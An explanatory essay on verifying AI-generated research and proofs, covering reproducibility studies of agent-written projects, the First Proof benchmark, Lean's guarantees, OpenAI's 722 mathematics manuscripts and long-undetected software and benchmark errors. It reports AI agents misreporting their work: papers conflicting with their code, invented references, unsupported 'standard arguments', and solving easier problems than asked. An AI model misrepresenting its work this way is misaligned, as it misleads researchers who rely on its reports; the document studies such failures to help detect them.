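Getting the same number by rerunning the code does not guarantee that the code does what the paper describes. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 research projects carried out by AI agents. Of these, 92 could not be checked, mostly because data or trained models were missing. Of the other 96 projects, 33 reproduced their reported numbers, but only 25 of those also did what their papers described.

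One of the 96 projects claimed that a technique reduced its error from 0.1829 to 0.1539, but its code used a different technique. Someone who ran the code and got 0.1539 could wrongly conclude that the technique in the paper worked.

Of the 96 projects, 28 had at least one conflict between the paper and the code. The most common conflicts were methods that differed substantially from the description (10 cases) and data leakage (7 cases). Conflicts occurred in 24% of the projects that reproduced their numbers and 32% of those that didn't, so reproducing the numbers was only weak evidence that the description was right.

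Shen and colleagues built a tool, ReAgent, that reads the code as well as running it. Reading the code allowed it to catch seven of the eight projects that had the right numbers but the wrong description. Its published accuracy figures imply that it found 23 of the 28 projects with conflicts but also wrongly flagged 16 of the 68 without them, so a person has to check what it reports. The projects all came from one research system, and the rates may not apply to projects from other systems.

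A failure to reproduce a number doesn't always mean the number is wrong. One project reported a score of 32.24, but ReAgent got 30.66 and could run only part of the process, because a file that should have held a trained model contained a web page. ReAgent recorded this as blocked, not as a contradiction.

### Rebuilding the analysis from its description

A person who reads the code may accept a questionable step because it looks deliberate. It can help to have somebody write the analysis again from the written description, without the code. This is a kind of differential test. If the results disagree, one of the analyses may contain an error, or the description may have left something out.

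Suppose 12 of the 300 pupils outside the breakfast club missed the summer reading test, and the model's program counted their scores as 0. Pupils usually score about 100, so each of the 12 appears to have lost about 100 points. That lowers the group's average improvement by about 4 points, enough to account for the club's whole benefit. Shuffling the attendance records wouldn't expose this, because it spreads the 12 pupils across both groups. But someone writing the analysis again would have to decide how to handle the missing scores, and might leave those pupils out.

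A model in a fresh conversation can rebuild the work from its description, though it may make the same mistake as the first. It also has to be good enough to follow the description, and until recently models often weren't.

### The debate experiment

In August 2026, an AI safety researcher described a test of this ability. The researcher had given 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, three attempts each to reproduce a 2018 experiment on debate as a way to supervise AI.

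In the experiment, a small program called the judge learns to recognise handwritten digits from only six pixels. Two debaters then argue over an image, one for the true digit and the other for a false one. They take turns revealing pixels, and after six the judge picks a winner. The debaters choose their pixels with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many possible sequences of moves and favours those that lead to good results.

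The researcher scored each attempt against a list of 14 requirements. Attempts by GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly correct but had subtle errors. In one, the code lacked a minus sign on the liar's turns. A move that is good for the honest debater is bad for the liar, so the program should reverse the score when the liar chooses. Without the minus sign, the code still runs normally, but the liar picks the pixels that help its opponent.

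A game with one move each shows the effect. The percentages are the judge's confidence in the true digit:

| Honest debater reveals | Liar's two possible replies lead to | Correct liar chooses | Liar without the minus sign chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel A | 90% or 30% | 30% | 90% |
| Pixel B | 70% or 60% | 60% | 70% |

The honest debater picks B in the correct program and the judge ends up 60% confident in the truth, whereas in the faulty program the debater picks A and the judge ends up 90% confident. Someone hoping to show that debate helps the judge find the truth would welcome the faulty result.

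Some of the checks would expose the error and others would miss it:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compare with the published accuracy | May expose it, if the judge's accuracy is suspiciously high |
| Work out a tiny game by hand | Exposes it |
| Train the judge on shuffled labels | Probably exposes it |
| Replace the liar's choices with random ones | Exposes it |
| Look for test images in the training set | Misses it |
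| Trace the reported accuracy to its log | Misses it |
| Rebuild the program from the description | Exposes it, unless the new version has the same error |

Replacing the liar's choices with random ones is a quick check that needs no answer key, because a real opponent should do at least as much harm as random choices. In the small game, this raises the correct program's result from 60% to an average of 65%. It lowers the faulty program's result from 90% to 60%, which shows that the "liar" was helping.

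A judge trained on shuffled labels learns nothing about digits, so the honest debater has no advantage and should win about half the time, provided the two debaters go first equally often. If both debaters are actually working toward the true answer, the honest one will probably win more than half the time. Tracing the reported number back to the program's output would not reveal this error, because the program did produce that number.

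### Tasks that look uncheckable

Almost all the attempts failed to reproduce the experiment until GPT-5, when most succeeded. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The researcher argues that in 2023 the task would have looked impossible to check automatically, because the attempts were so poor that a checker could hardly have told them apart. The same 14 requirements became useful once models could write partly correct programs. On this view, a task may look uncheckable today only because models' attempts at it are still poor.

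This is convincing for the debate experiment, but that experiment had already been published, so the researcher could work out a complete list of what a correct version needed. Nobody can do that for a question whose answer is unknown. Better attempts may make some research tasks easier to check, but one example can't show how many.

Counting how many requirements a program meets is also better for measuring progress than for deciding whether to accept a result. A program could meet 13 of the 14 requirements and still be useless if it fails the one requiring the debaters to compete.

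### Accurate reports of weak experiments

Even if every number is genuine, the experiment may be too small or badly chosen to support its conclusion. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three coding agents wrote 39 computer science papers each, 117 in total. An AI reviewer that read only the papers gave those by Claude Code an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as papers people submitted to the ICLR conference (5.42).

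That reviewer was a poor judge of quality. It gave the conference's accepted papers only 0.25 points more than its rejected ones, while human reviewers had put them 1.52 points apart. When AI reviewers could also see the code and logs, the agents' average scores fell by 0.42 to 0.86 points. The researchers then inspected every paper themselves:

| Agent | Papers that conflict with their code or results | Papers with false references | Papers with too little evidence |
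|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 77% | 72% | 82% |

Of the three agents, Codex reported its results most faithfully, so tracing its numbers would have found few problems. But more of its papers than Claude Code's had too little evidence, often because it ran small pilot studies. None of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference. All three agents now have newer versions, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

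Kirgis and colleagues found similar weaknesses with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the programming without help, and the researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented any results. But the people who wrote the original papers scored the agents' versions 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent tried a few ways of detecting when a model's data had changed. When these failed, it concluded that nothing inside the model could help, which a reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy.

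The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them harsher. The test also covered only two questions, though a repeat of one with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

AI reviewers had already raised many of the same objections while the agents were working. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and gave serious flaws about as much weight as trivial ones. Someone using a model to review an analysis could have each objection graded, as OSVerify does, and have the agent address the substantial ones by running new experiments instead of rewriting the text.

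### Looking at the results

In the X-ray experiments, Luthra and colleagues kept every message between the scientist and the agents, and used models to work out who had introduced, noticed and fixed each error. Across three sessions, 59% to 68% of corrections involved at least two participants. One participant made, noticed and fixed the error alone in only 7% to 13% of corrections. These figures come from one scientist working with one set of agents, and they leave out errors that nobody noticed.

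The agents often found faults by reading code and logs, while the scientist often found them by looking at pictures of the results. In one case, the scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 millimetres apart, and the lead agent confirmed that the setting was correct. But the scientist saw on a map of the measurements that the points were still on a 0.05-millimetre grid. The setting had no effect until another agent fixed the code.

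The head teacher can do something similar by plotting each pupil's first reading score against their second. The 12 pupils who missed the summer test would appear in a row at zero, far from everyone else, even though the averages in the report looked normal.

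## Checking mathematical proofs

Each statement in a proof has to follow from earlier ones, so a single false step undermines everything that depends on it, even if every other step is sound. By contrast, if one of the breakfast club's 100 members has a reading score that is 10 points too high, the club's average is off by a tenth of a point and the conclusion still stands.

Take the claim that if you multiply four consecutive positive whole numbers, the result is always divisible by 48. Here is a short proof:

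1. Any three consecutive numbers include a multiple of 3 and at least one even number, so the product is divisible by 6.
2. Two of the four numbers are even, and one of those is a multiple of 4, so the product is divisible by 8.
3. A number divisible by both 6 and 8 is divisible by 6 × 8, which is 48.

The first two steps are correct, but the third is false, because 24 is divisible by 6 and by 8 but not by 48. The claim is also false, since 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. Step 3 misuses a real theorem, which applies only when the two divisors have no common factor, whereas 6 and 8 are both even. Using 3 and 8 instead gives a correct proof that the product is always divisible by 24.

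A false step can still lead to a true conclusion. If the proof had gone on to conclude that the product is divisible by 12, that would have been true, but this argument would not have proved it.

A longer proof has more steps that could be wrong. If a proof has 200 steps and each independently has a 99.5% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37%.

### What a referee does

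The experts who check a mathematics paper before a journal publishes it, called referees, often test special cases. For example, the claim that the product of four consecutive whole numbers is always divisible by 48 fails for 1 × 2 × 3 × 4, which is 24. But it holds for 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, which is 1,680, or 35 × 48, and for the products that start with 6, 7 and 8. Someone who tried only those would be wrongly reassured, so it is best to include the smallest and most extreme cases.

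Referees also look for a counterexample to each lemma, not just to the final theorem. A lemma is often easier to test, because it may be about ordinary numbers even when the theorem is about something much harder to calculate. A computer can do some of the searching. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system in which one model writes a proof, another criticises it, and a separate agent runs mathematical software. That agent found counterexamples to several claims in the draft proofs.

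The third job is to look up each theorem the proof cites and check that its conditions hold. This would reveal the error in step 3 even if the referee never thought to try 1, 2, 3 and 4.

The amount of detail in an AI-written proof is a poor guide to which steps a referee should check hardest. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports on a test of AI systems using research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. The systems tended to work through routine parts meticulously and skip over the hardest steps. In some solutions, they asserted that a key claim followed from "standard arguments" or cited papers that did not contain the result.

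A user who can't follow a proof can ask a model to list every result the proof uses but doesn't prove, along with each result's source and the conditions under which it holds. An expert can check that list much faster than the whole proof, although the list may be incomplete.

### Four common failures

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, sorted the mistakes that mathematicians had described in First Proof's first batch into four types:

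| Failure | What the model does | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | Cites a paper or lemma that doesn't exist | Look it up |
| Smuggled premise | Asserts a difficult claim with no proof or source | Ask for a proof of that claim |
| Changed problem | Solves an easier problem than the one set | Compare the two statements word by word |
| Missing link between parts | Proves that each part works but not that they fit together | Check the places where the parts meet |

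The last type is like a set of town maps that are each accurate but whose roads don't join at the edges.

One first-batch question was whether a certain way of assigning probabilities would still give probability zero to the same events after a shift. The correct answer is no. The model's answer relied on an unproved, false premise, that these probabilities were equivalent to a simpler, well-understood set, and described it as "a fundamental result". The rest of the reasoning followed correctly from that premise to the wrong answer.

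Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also examined eight proofs that an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote for three of the questions. All eight were wrong, and each contained at least one smuggled premise. The researchers confirmed none of the 22 citations as invented, though they could not determine whether six were real. Checking that the references exist would therefore have done little to expose these errors.

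They then searched the proofs for phrases such as "well-known" and had a model judge the sentences it found. This caught unsupported premises in four of the eight proofs. The other four contained no such phrases and mostly applied real results where their conditions failed, as step 3 does above. All five confirmed warnings were right, but correct proofs also use phrases like "well-known", and the sample contained none, so the test doesn't measure how often the search would raise a false alarm on a correct proof.

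### First Proof's second batch

First Proof began in February 2026 as an informal experiment with ten problems and no official grading. The organisers found some of the solutions nearly impossible to check, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. OpenAI tried all ten problems and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

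The second batch, in June 2026, was more formal. Mathematicians supplied ten problems that they had solved in at most eight pages, and a referee checked each solution. The organisers then gave four AI systems 24 hours to solve the problems without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses from academic teams, including the team that built ProofCouncil. A harness is software that calls AI models many times to work on a problem.

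The systems produced 39 solutions. Thirty referees graded them without knowing which system had written which. Two or three referees graded each solution. The possible grades were essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject.

Abouzaid and colleagues separated minor from major revisions by asking referees whether they were confident enough in a competent mathematician's ability to fix the error that nobody would need to check the correction. The same test is useful for any AI-written work with a known error. If someone would need to check the correction, the output isn't ready to accept.

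On seven of the ten problems, at least one system got one of the top two grades. On two more, the best solution needed major revisions, and on the last one no system made substantial progress. Schmitt and colleagues report that ProofCouncil got passing grades on six problems and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on four of nine, excluding one on which it submitted nothing because of technical errors. First Proof (2026) later gave figures that imply totals of seven and five, respectively. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* put the best result at "six or seven", so at least one verdict was probably borderline.

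ProofCouncil's own checks sometimes agreed with the referees and sometimes didn't. On one problem, a critic with memory of recent drafts accepted the proof in seven rounds, but a critic without that memory rejected it each time. The referees agreed that the solution was incomplete. On another, a critic accepted a proof that the referees rejected because it relied on a technical claim that its references didn't support. On a third, the critic rejected every version of a proof that the referees judged correct but in need of minor revisions.

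Schmitt and colleagues showed the wrongly accepted proof to GPT-5.5 Pro, which partly identified the weak point but rated the proof as needing only minor revisions. After being shown the human solution, the model changed its rating to major revisions. Without that solution, it had found the right place but underestimated how serious the problem was.

### A penalty for wrong proofs

First Proof introduced negative scores in its third batch, in October 2026, to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for declining to answer.

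To see the effect, suppose a right proof scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and a system has a probability p of being right. Its average score from submitting is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Submitting a proof raises a system's expected score only if the proof has more than a 50% chance of being right, so a system with a 30% chance does better by declining. If wrong proofs scored 0 instead of losing points, the system would lose nothing by submitting every guess, and the referees would have to read them all.

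Suppose a system has a 90% chance of being right on each of six problems and a 20% chance on each of the other four. If it answers all ten, 62% of its proofs will be right on average. If it answers only the first six, 90% will be. Skipping the other four loses 0.8 correct proofs on average, but referees have 3.2 fewer wrong ones to check. Skipping problems this way works only if the system can estimate its chances, and a model's confidence is often a poor guide to whether it is right.

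Thirty reviewers graded the work of five systems on ten problems. ProofCouncil answered nine correctly, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, answered seven on its own. Every solution from the system built on Kimi K3, which anyone can download, contained major errors. Anthropic's system, Siege, left some problems unanswered. Every problem received at least one correct solution, not counting faults in writing and citation.

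ProofCouncil's results can't be combined into a score of 15 out of 20 research problems, because it used newer models in the third batch and the problems were different. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) also allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages instead of eight, and its referees scored correctness, writing and attribution separately instead of giving one overall grade. The penalty also changed when it made sense to answer. ProofCouncil's improvement from six to nine is good evidence of progress, but ten problems per batch are too few to measure that progress precisely, even if the two sets were equally hard.

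Correct proofs may still be hard to use. Referees found that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for writing. Unclear writing makes a proof slower to check, and a missing citation can hide that a step depends on someone else's result.

### Correct answers to a different question

Before entering the second batch, Schmitt and colleagues tried ProofCouncil on 30 open problems from working mathematicians and received reviews of 21 results. No reviewer reported that an output falsely claimed to solve the stated problem, but two outputs had correctly solved easier versions of their problems. The critic was unlikely to detect this because it interpreted the question the same way as the author.

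A user can give a fresh model the proof without the original question, ask exactly what the proof shows, and compare the reply with the question. The most important differences are extra conditions, missing cases and weaker conclusions.

A counterexample can also refute a statement as written without refuting what the writer meant. In graph theory, a graph is a finite set of dots, some of which may be joined by lines. A tree is a connected graph with no loops, and a leaf is a dot with exactly one line. Someone might write that every tree has at least two leaves. A single dot with no lines is a tree with no leaves, so the sentence is false as written. But it is true for every larger tree, which is almost certainly what the writer meant.

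In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave GPT models 200 conjectures from recent papers. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. One counterexample was a graph with a single dot, and another was the trivial group, which has only one element. Some replies also suggested how to amend the conjecture to rule out the counterexample.

These counterexamples can be useful because another mathematician might rely on the faulty wording, but they don't settle the question the author had in mind. A second copy of the same model accepted 84% of the proposed answers, but experts might accept a different share.

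An answer can also be correct and address the right question without being new. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a study of AI work on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which separated contributions involving existing literature from other kinds of progress. Someone who only needs the answer may not mind if it was already published, but novelty matters a lot to someone who plans to publish it.

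### What Lean guarantees

A proof can also be written in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. A part of Lean called the kernel checks every step against the rules of logic. If the kernel accepts a complete proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions used. This is far stronger evidence than approval by a person or another model, because it doesn't depend on how convincing the argument sounds. For example, the kernel would reject step 3 of the proof about 48.

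Lean checks only the statement it receives. Suppose someone tries to state the false claim about 48 for every positive number n, but types n < 0 instead of n > 0:

```lean
theorem four_in_a_row (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) :
    48 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) * (n + 3) :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

The symbol ℕ means the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the second line means that 48 divides the product. None of these numbers is below zero, so no number meets the theorem's condition. Logicians count such a statement as true, and Lean accepts the proof. The proof shows only that the condition is impossible, so it proves nothing about 1 × 2 × 3 × 4.

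One way to catch this mistake is to ask for a number that meets the theorem's conditions. Another is to check whether the statement gives the expected result for a known case. In a larger theorem, an impossible condition may be spread across several definitions, so these checks are worth doing even if every line looks reasonable.

Lean's definitions can also differ from ordinary usage. In the natural numbers (ℕ), Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, because a natural number can't be negative. A theorem about subtraction can therefore have a valid proof but not mean what its author intended.

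The user should also check that the proof is complete. Lean accepts `sorry` in place of a missing argument and gives only a warning. The command `#print axioms` lists the assumptions behind a theorem, including any gap left by `sorry`. An unfamiliar axiom in that list could assume the difficult part of the proof.

Even so, a formal proof can greatly reduce what people have to read. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 199-page AI-written paper about the Riemann zeta function. The formal statement of its main result is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function already in Lean's standard mathematical library. An expert can compare those nine lines with the informal claim without reading the 199 pages. A result that needs many new definitions would take longer to check.

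### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

That paper was one of 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026. An unreleased model had produced them, and OpenAI grouped them into 372 families of related results. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Four days after publication, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

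OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after publishing them. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer conditions and an updated citation.

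Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it found the problems during an internal audit. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts, citing Scientific American.

Three withdrawals out of 722 (0.4%) are weak evidence of a low overall error rate, because one day was far too short for anyone to check everything. OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints it reviewed, though the main conclusions held.

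Another manuscript in the release, 62 pages long, claims that no algorithm can determine, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new results from the release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three manuscripts independently had a 90% chance of being right, the full argument would have about a 73% chance.

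Recording which claims depend on which makes errors easier to contain. In Ansatz, a research system that Jiang and colleagues built, withdrawing an accepted claim also removes every claim recorded as depending on it. This works only if the record is complete, because when an author uses a result without citing it, withdrawing that result can leave the dependent claim in place.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has called for OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. This would also help people judge the release. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. If, for illustration, it produced wrong proofs for 3,600 of them and OpenAI's checks mistakenly passed 2% of those, the release would contain 72 wrong results, a large share of its 372 families. The model may instead have declined to answer many of the problems.

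### Who has to check them

OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledged that results without a Lean proof might contain errors. It said it welcomed expert review and would withdraw papers it could not fix. It aimed to speed up mathematics and planned to fund workshops and conferences to help people understand the results. It had told Scientific American that it took responsibility for the correctness of earlier results and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians.

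Those standards are hard to apply to 722 manuscripts. In First Proof's second batch, 30 referees met for two days to grade 39 solutions, which is about a day and a half of expert time per solution. At that rate, 722 manuscripts would take roughly 1,100 working days. This estimate is crude because Lean proofs should save some of the work, while some of OpenAI's manuscripts are much longer than the 12 pages First Proof allowed. OpenAI says the average result took only about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro's computing to produce.

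Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, argued that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Experts could then have started by comparing short formal statements with the claims, and OpenAI would have had longer to find mistakes in the other manuscripts. This would have delayed some correct results that specialists could already be using. Since OpenAI decides what to release and when, it is reasonable to expect it to do more of the checking before asking others to help.

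Even finding the manuscripts worth checking takes work. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his area and thought seven were relevant. Only one of those seven had been formally verified. He expected mathematicians to take time to accept the results. The Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

The Harvard mathematician Michael Douglas said OpenAI's release of AI-written math papers marked the start of a new era for mathematics. Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. An independent panel of mathematicians consulted by OpenAI has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

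On 29 November, Infobae still reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. It also cited a report in The Conversation that OpenAI had corrected further manuscripts whose errors invalidated their conclusions. Most of the results therefore depended on people reading the proofs, and the rest needed someone to confirm that Lean had checked the intended statement.

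## Why some errors last for years and how they are found

A post office asks an LLM for a program that calculates parcel postage. The clerks test it, find nothing wrong, and start using it for about 100 parcels a day. But the program undercharges for parcels that weigh exactly 2 kilograms and are going to an island, which make up one in 10,000 parcels.

Nobody will discover this fault until a parcel triggers it and somebody notices that the price is wrong.

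### How long a fault can last

If a fraction t of uses trigger a fault, and people notice a fraction d of the wrong results, the average number of uses before discovery is

1 / (t × d)

Suppose somebody notices one wrong price in 20. Finding the error then takes 10,000 × 20 = 200,000 parcels on average, or about five and a half years. If somebody noticed every wrong price, it would take 10,000 parcels, or 100 days.

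How long the fault lasts depends a lot on luck. With these numbers, there is an even chance that someone finds it within about four years and a 16% chance that it lasts more than ten.

More users find a fault sooner, but only after it has done as much damage. If 100 post offices used the program and shared their complaints, they would discover the fault after 20 days on average. By then, about 20 customers would have paid the wrong price, the same number as in the single post office.

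The formula counts every parcel as a separate chance to discover the fault. If one customer sends the same parcel to the same island every week and never checks the price, the fault will probably last longer than the formula predicts.

People seldom complain about a mistake in their favour, as with the library's late fees. They are also less likely to notice a wrong result that they expected. If the post office's website copies the formula, the prices at the counter and online will agree, so both will look right. If the tests are based on the same misreading of the price list as the program, they will pass.

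### Faults that wait for larger inputs

Binary search is a standard way to find an item in a sorted list. The program looks at the middle item, discards the half that can't contain the target, and repeats. To find the middle, it adds the positions of the two ends and divides by 2.

In Java, an ordinary whole number can't be larger than 2,147,483,647. If a sum goes over that limit, it wraps around to a negative number. Suppose the search has narrowed to positions 1,200,000,000 to 1,300,000,000. The middle is 1,250,000,000, but the program calculates −897,483,648, a position that doesn't exist.

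Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported this fault in code he had written for Java's standard library, where it had been for about nine years before it broke someone's program. The same fault had lasted two decades in the version in Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls*, although he had proved that program correct and tested it. Bentley had described the faulty line as averaging the two positions, which is true in ordinary arithmetic but not when their sum is too large for the computer.

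The fault lasted because it occurs only with lists of roughly a billion items, which were inconceivable in the 1980s but had become common at companies such as Google by 2006. In Java, at least, it was easy to notice once it happened, because the program stopped with an error. A program can therefore work for years and then fail because its users now have more data.

The usual repair is to add half the distance between the two ends to the lower one, which never produces a number over the limit. Bloch's post also suggested a repair for C and C++, but he replaced it in February 2008 after a reader pointed out that the rules of C did not guarantee it would work.

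### Wrong results that look normal

In 2001, Geoffrey Chang and a colleague published the structure of MsbA, a protein that moves substances across bacterial membranes. They had fired X-rays at crystals of the protein and converted the measurements with a program from their laboratory. The program swapped two sets of values, which reversed the sign of the difference between them.

This mistake produces a mirror image of the correct protein map. The researchers then fitted a model with normal geometry into the reversed map, so nearly every atom was in the wrong place.

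In *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, Jeffrey (2009) examined why nobody had caught the mistake. He took measurements from two other proteins, reversed the sign, and processed both versions. The usual quality statistics were almost the same for the right and wrong data. The reversal was visible in a detailed map but very hard to see when he blurred the map to the level of detail in the first MsbA study.

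Crystallographers set aside some measurements when fitting a model, then check how well the model fits them. The MsbA model's poor fit should have raised suspicion, but the researchers blamed disorder in the crystal and fitted 16 copies of the model at once. This improved the fit, because so many copies can fit almost anything. Jeffrey thought the researchers had cared more about getting the fit into a publishable range than about checking the model against the map.

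By 2005, four more papers had followed, some on a second protein, EmrE. Each new structure came with its own measurements, but Jeffrey found that the earlier structures had influenced how the researchers interpreted the later maps. Gawrylewski reports in *Retractions unsettle structural bio* that other papers had cited the five 729 times. Chang told her that he had not questioned the software at the time.

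Some people had noticed that something was wrong. In 2003, another group had published a completely different structure of EmrE (recounted in Korkhov and Tate, *An emerging consensus for the structure of EmrE*, 2009). Christopher Higgins, who studied similar proteins, told Gawrylewski that his group "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". The biochemist Gregory Petsko wrote that some scientists could not publish results that contradicted the structures, and that at least one had a grant application rejected for the same reason (quoted on a programming blog, Third Bit, *Sign Error => Five Papers Retracted*, 2007).

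The postage calculation leaves out how hard it is to convince others of an error that is already the accepted answer. In September 2006, Roger Dawson and Kasper Locher published a detailed structure of a related protein that clearly conflicted with Chang's. Chang and his colleagues began retracting the papers that December. They could probably have found the mistake in 2001 by running their program on measurements from a protein with a known structure, as long as the measurements were detailed enough to distinguish the structure from its mirror image.

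### Tests that share the assumption

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) shows which parts of the brain seem to become active during a task. Researchers often look for clusters, which are groups of neighbouring points that all seem active. Clusters also appear by chance, so the software has to estimate how large a chance cluster is likely to be. That size depends on how similar neighbouring points are when nothing is happening.

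The most common programs assumed that this similarity fades quickly with distance, following a bell-shaped curve. In real scans it fades more slowly, so large clusters occur by chance more often than the software calculates. Researchers had mostly tested the methods on simulated scans, because real ones are expensive. A simulation built on the same assumption as the software can't show that the assumption is wrong.

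By 2015, laboratories had begun sharing their scans. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, took scans of 396 healthy people resting in the scanner. They divided the people into random groups and ran nearly two million analyses as if the people had been doing a task. As in the head teacher's shuffled attendance test, any effect they found had to be false. The false alarm rate should have been 5%, but in the worst case it was about 60%.

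Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson also found a bug about 15 years old in AFNI, one of the three programs they tested. The bug was a small part of the problem, although news reports made much of it. In one example from their 2017 paper, *Reply to Cox et al. and Kessler et al*, fixing it lowered the false alarm rate from 31.0% to 27.1%, which removed only about 15% of the excess over 5%. Most of the rest came from the false assumption. Someone who finds a real fault should still check whether it is large enough to explain the wrong result.

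The researchers' own paper, *Cluster failure* (2016), also needed correcting. It questioned the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies, roughly the number of papers that mentioned fMRI at all. In NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols estimated how many used the method with the worst problems. He took the 80% of papers with original data, then the 59% of those that corrected for making many comparisons, the 79% of those that used clusters and the 24% of those with the loosest settings, which left about 3,500. Those papers aren't all wrong, since a strong effect would survive a stricter test. The journal, PNAS, at first declined to publish a correction but published one that August.

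Faults in machine-learning code can stay hidden for a similar reason, since a model usually still learns something when its training program is wrong. To save memory, people often split a large batch of training text into pieces and combine the results, which should give the same answer as processing the whole batch at once. In October 2024, developers found that Transformers, Hugging Face's popular library for training language models, could get this wrong because it averaged the model's error within each piece and then averaged those averages.

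Suppose a training batch is split into two pieces, one with 10 words and an average error of 2, and the other with 90 words and an average error of 1. The average error over all 100 words is 1.1, but the average of the two averages is 1.5 because it gives the short piece too much weight. Training still ran and the models still improved, which hid the fault. People found it by comparing split batches with whole ones, which is a metamorphic test.

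### Faults in the answer key

AI developers measure their models with benchmarks, which are sets of problems with reference answers or tests. An error in a benchmark can last because people usually assume the model is wrong when its answer disagrees with the benchmark.

OpenAI released the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after people had screened all 500 of its problems. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* described an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular details of the code, so they rejected many programs that worked.

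If no model could legitimately solve those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so flaws in the benchmark may have caused many of the models' remaining failures.

OpenAI audited only problems that its model often failed, so it was likely to find tests that reject correct programs and to miss tests that accept wrong ones. Yu and colleagues found many tests in the same benchmark that accept wrong programs. OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken.

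Answer keys in mathematics have similar faults. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI runs with support from OpenAI. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were right but had people check them before changing anything. A month later it released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

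Better models make errors in an answer key easier to find. Suppose the key is wrong on 10% of problems, a model is wrong on 5%, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. They then disagree on 14.5% of problems, and the key is wrong in about two-thirds of those. If the model were wrong on 40% of problems, the key would be wrong in only about a fifth of the disagreements, so each error found would take far more checking. In practice, the errors may not be independent, because the model may have learned the same wrong answer from the same textbook.

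### Errors nobody looked for

Some errors last even though they are easy to detect. Anyone can check whether a reference in a research paper exists, but few readers do. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues used AI to check the references in nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 cited work that didn't exist, according to Retraction Watch, a news site about withdrawn research. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

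Nature reports on an analysis of nearly 18,000 papers from three computer science conferences. In that analysis, 2.6% of the 2025 papers had at least one reference that may have been invented, up from about 0.3% in 2024.

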